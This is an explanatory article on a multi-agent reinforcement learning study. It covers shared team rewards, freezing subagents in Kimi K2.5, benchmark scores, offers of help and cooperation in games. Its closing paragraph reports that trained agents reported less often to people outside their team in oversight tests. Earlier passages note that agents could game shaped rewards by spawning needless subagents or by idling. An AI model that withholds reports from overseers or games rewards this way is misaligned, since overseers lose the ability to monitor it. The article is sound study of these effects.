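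A time limit makes help more valuable. Suppose a specialist spends 10 minutes explaining a bug and saves its teammate 40. The team gains 30 minutes of work, which it can use to pass more tests before the deadline. If there were no deadline, the teammate might eventually find the bug alone, and the team would earn the same reward without the help. The limit starts at two hours, so that the model can learn from shorter attempts first, and rises to just over five. In a typical update, 35% to 50% of attempts reach the limit. In the others, saving time brings no extra reward unless it also leads to a better result.

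Because the agents share one set of weights, the model learns from every role at once. Sharing weights also makes a lazy agent less likely to develop, because a fifth of the attempts have no specialists and idling in those attempts earns no reward. The model could still learn to idle only when it has teammates.

The update rule, CISPO, may help with rare behaviour because it avoids the PPO limit that Malenfant and Richards suspected of holding MAPPO back. It weights each token by its new probability divided by its old one and caps this weight at 5, so a token that has become much more likely still contributes to the update.

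The starting model probably matters at least as much as any of these choices. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained it on 38,374 examples from another language model, GLM-5.2. When reinforcement learning begins, an agent that receives a bug report can already read it, find the line and change the code. In the inequality from the first section, p is therefore already well above zero, and the giver doesn't have to keep giving while the recipient learns to use the help.

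The training data contain some evidence that the signal favours cooperation. Zarov and colleagues compared teams' advantages on long tasks late in training with the share of working time each team spent coordinating. Teams that spent almost none or more than 40% scored below the average for their task. Small teams did best at 5–15% and larger teams at 15–20%. The differences were small, and teams that were already struggling may have had more to discuss.

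### Kimi K2.5 and the case for freezing the helpers

Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.5 also has a coordinator that creates subagents and gives them tasks. The company announced that the model can direct up to 100 subagents in parallel. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), training updated the coordinator but not the subagents, to avoid ambiguous credit and instability.

Freezing the subagents leaves the coordinator as the only learner. If a subagent completes a certain kind of task seven times in ten, it will still do so after the coordinator's next update, so changes in the subagents don't alter the value of delegating that task. But the subagents can't learn to write clearer reports or ask for missing information, however often their mistakes lower the team's reward.

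Early in training, a coordinator may also do everything itself and never discover that delegation is useful. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes the reward that Kimi used to prevent this:

coordinator's reward = task result + λ₁ × reward for parallel speed-up + λ₂ × reward for subagents that finish.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, because otherwise the coordinator could earn reward by creating subagents it doesn't need. Avalon-M1 also encourages larger teams, by reducing a team's reward for every specialist it could have hired but didn't. The researchers describe no plan to phase out this penalty, so large teams in Avalon-M1 are not evidence that the extra specialists helped.

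*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) describes a compromise between individual and shared rewards for teams that search for information. The coordinator and subagents share one model and learn from the same attempts. A separate judge estimates whether each subagent's report contributed to the answer. When the contribution is unclear, the subagent learns from the team's result instead. The researchers also object to freezing the subagents when one model fills both roles, because the coordinator would practise with the old subagents and then have to work with updated ones.

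Zarov and colleagues update every agent without such a judge. They cite earlier StarCraft experiments in which PPO agents trained on the team reward alone performed as well as agents trained with methods designed for credit assignment.

### Scores with and without a team

Over the 200 updates, the average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training set rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. Scores improved on 12 of the 16, and the largest gain was on a test of research reports, from 34.7% to 54.8%. These averages include the model working alone and in teams of three sizes, so they measure general improvement at the tasks as well as any improvement in teamwork.

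The table shows percentage scores after training. In the "same tokens" column, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as much as the eight-specialist team. In the last column, eight agents worked independently, and the same model then chose one of their answers.

| Benchmark | Alone | Up to 2 specialists | Up to 4 | Up to 8 | Alone, same tokens | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
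| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| IMO-ProofBench Advanced (mathematics) | 23.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| DRACO-Internal (research reports) | 50.5 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| BrowseComp-Internal (search) | 19.3 | 29.3 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 Hard (coding) | 27.5 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (coding) | 48.3 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

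Teams with up to eight specialists beat the single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks and scored 3.6 points higher on average across all 16. They did no better on the coding benchmarks, scoring lower on the two in the table and about the same on a third, ProgramBench. Teams with up to two specialists did better on SWE-Bench Pro, but that test has only 51 tasks, so the difference is 18 solved against 14.

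Much of the gain elsewhere came from extra computation. On the benchmarks where the eight-specialist team beat the single agent, the single agent recovered about four fifths of the improvement when allowed to write as many tokens as the team. Eight separate agents also came within a point of the team on average. The team's main advantage was speed. By the paper's estimate, it took a third as long as the single agent with the same token allowance, and a little over half as long as the eight separate agents.

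Training seemed to teach the model how to use a team. Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA trained from the same base model, scored 2.7 points lower on average with eight specialists than it did working alone in the same system. Some of that drop may come from unfamiliar tools rather than poor cooperation.

The way teams divided their work also changed, although all agents received the same credit. In projects that built software from scratch, the share of opening plans that gave each specialist its own component fell from 71% to 36%. Plans in which one agent wrote most of the code while others tested and reviewed it rose from 22% to 49%. When the CEO's plan leads to good results, training makes its tokens more likely, as it does for any other tokens, even without identifying which role was responsible.

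The amount of code grew more slowly than the number of specialists. On long tasks, it grew roughly as the number of specialists to the power 0.41, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as one. Lazy agents could cause this, but so could tasks that need only a certain amount of code. Output grew faster with team size on open-ended tasks, which gives some support to the second explanation.

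### Offers of help

A collective reward gives specialists an incentive to help each other, so Zarov and colleagues checked the specialists' reasoning for plans or offers to help a teammate. Among attempts with at least two specialists, the share containing such a plan or offer rose from 10% at the start of training towards 60% near the end.

Late offers were often more specific. In a football-betting task, a specialist searched the shared files for a prediction model, found none, and messaged the teammate building it to ask about its status and offer help. In another project, a specialist offered either to draft an interpreter or to review its teammate's version.

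Longer attempts could explain part of the rise, since their average length grew from 1.3 to 2.5 hours. But if the chance of an offer per hour had stayed the same, the share of attempts with an offer would have risen only from 10% to about 18%. Larger teams would also raise this share, because an attempt counts if any specialist makes an offer.

An offer helps the team only if the teammate accepts it, the specialist does something useful, and the result improves the team's work. Zarov and colleagues don't report how often this happened, or whether teams with more offers earned more reward. An offer takes only a sentence to write, so the spread of offers is weak evidence of their value. Thumbs-up reactions also spread, rising from about 0.5 to 8 per attempt.

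The peer review figures come closer to measuring completed help because they cover messages that assess a teammate's work and give a verdict. The share of teams with at least one such review rose from 40% to 67%. The tokens agents used to write and read reviews rose from about 900 to 2,900 per hour, and longer attempts alone can't explain that increase.

In one programming task, a test engineer traced a failing test to a teammate's function and proposed a correction. The teammate applied it, and the team's score rose to 36 out of 37. This is a single example that the researchers chose. Reviews can also do harm. In a chemistry task, one specialist wrongly corrected a ring of four carbon atoms to a ring of three, and the original author had to explain the mistake.

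The cause of the increase is also uncertain. The researchers did not train a comparison team with per-agent credit, such as the counterfactual credit used in smaller language model teams, or one whose specialists learned only from their own rewards. They also lacked the computing power to train a single agent on the same tasks. The experiment therefore shows that a team can improve without per-agent credit, but not whether such credit would have taught the team to help sooner or more effectively.

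A more direct test would replace offers with neutral messages and compare the results, much as Chen and colleagues do in C3. This would take a lot of compute for tasks that last hours, but it would measure the effect of the help itself.

### Cooperation outside training

Zarov and colleagues also used games the model had not trained on to test versions of it from different points in training. One was a public goods game, a social dilemma in which each agent decides how much of its money to put into a common fund that benefits everyone.

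At step 100 of training, agents contributed 81% of their money on average. At step 150 they contributed 31%, and at the end they contributed about half, similar to step 50. Agents always began generously, but from step 150 on, contributions often collapsed as the game continued. In 71% of games from step 150 on, nobody contributed anything in the last round, compared with 23% at step 100. When agents could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training.

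The stag hunt produced a clearer trend. At least six of eight agents had to choose the stag for the hunt to succeed, while an agent that chose the hare was guaranteed 4 tokens. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of successful hunts in three rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47. The agents became less willing to rely on each other. Choosing the stag didn't mean giving up reward to help others, since a successful hunt is the best outcome for everyone.

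This caution can be reasonable once other agents share it. If each of the seven other agents independently chooses the stag with probability 0.56, at least five of them do so only about 34% of the time. If a failed hunt earns nothing, a successful one must then be worth almost 12 tokens to match, on average, the 4 from the hare. If the others choose the stag 98% of the time, success is almost certain.

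The researchers conclude that the model's cooperation came to depend more on whether it brought a benefit during the game or the rules enforced it, and that the model became neither simply selfish nor simply devoted to the group. The agents' reasoning in the stag hunt fits this conclusion. The share of agents that mentioned the safe reward rose from 84% at step 50 to at least 96% from step 150 on, while openly self-interested language did not increase. The results of a fishing game also fit, since agents at every stage stayed close to the sustainable quota and never exhausted the stock.

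The evidence is weaker for the public goods game, where contributions at the end were no lower than at step 50. The model's behaviour in that game also has a simpler explanation. During training, all agents on a team shared the same reward, so the model never had to choose between its own reward and the group's and had little opportunity to learn what to do when the two conflict.

The resulting cooperation could be narrow. In a game with two teams, the share of tokens that agents spent on harming the other team fell from 56% at step 50 to 10–12% near the end of training. But agents kept most of the tokens they saved or gave them to their own team, and never put more than 1% of their tokens into a fund that would have benefited both teams. In separate tests of oversight, agents' reports to people outside the team fell persistently in two of three scenarios. Such reports had earned no reward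 in training.
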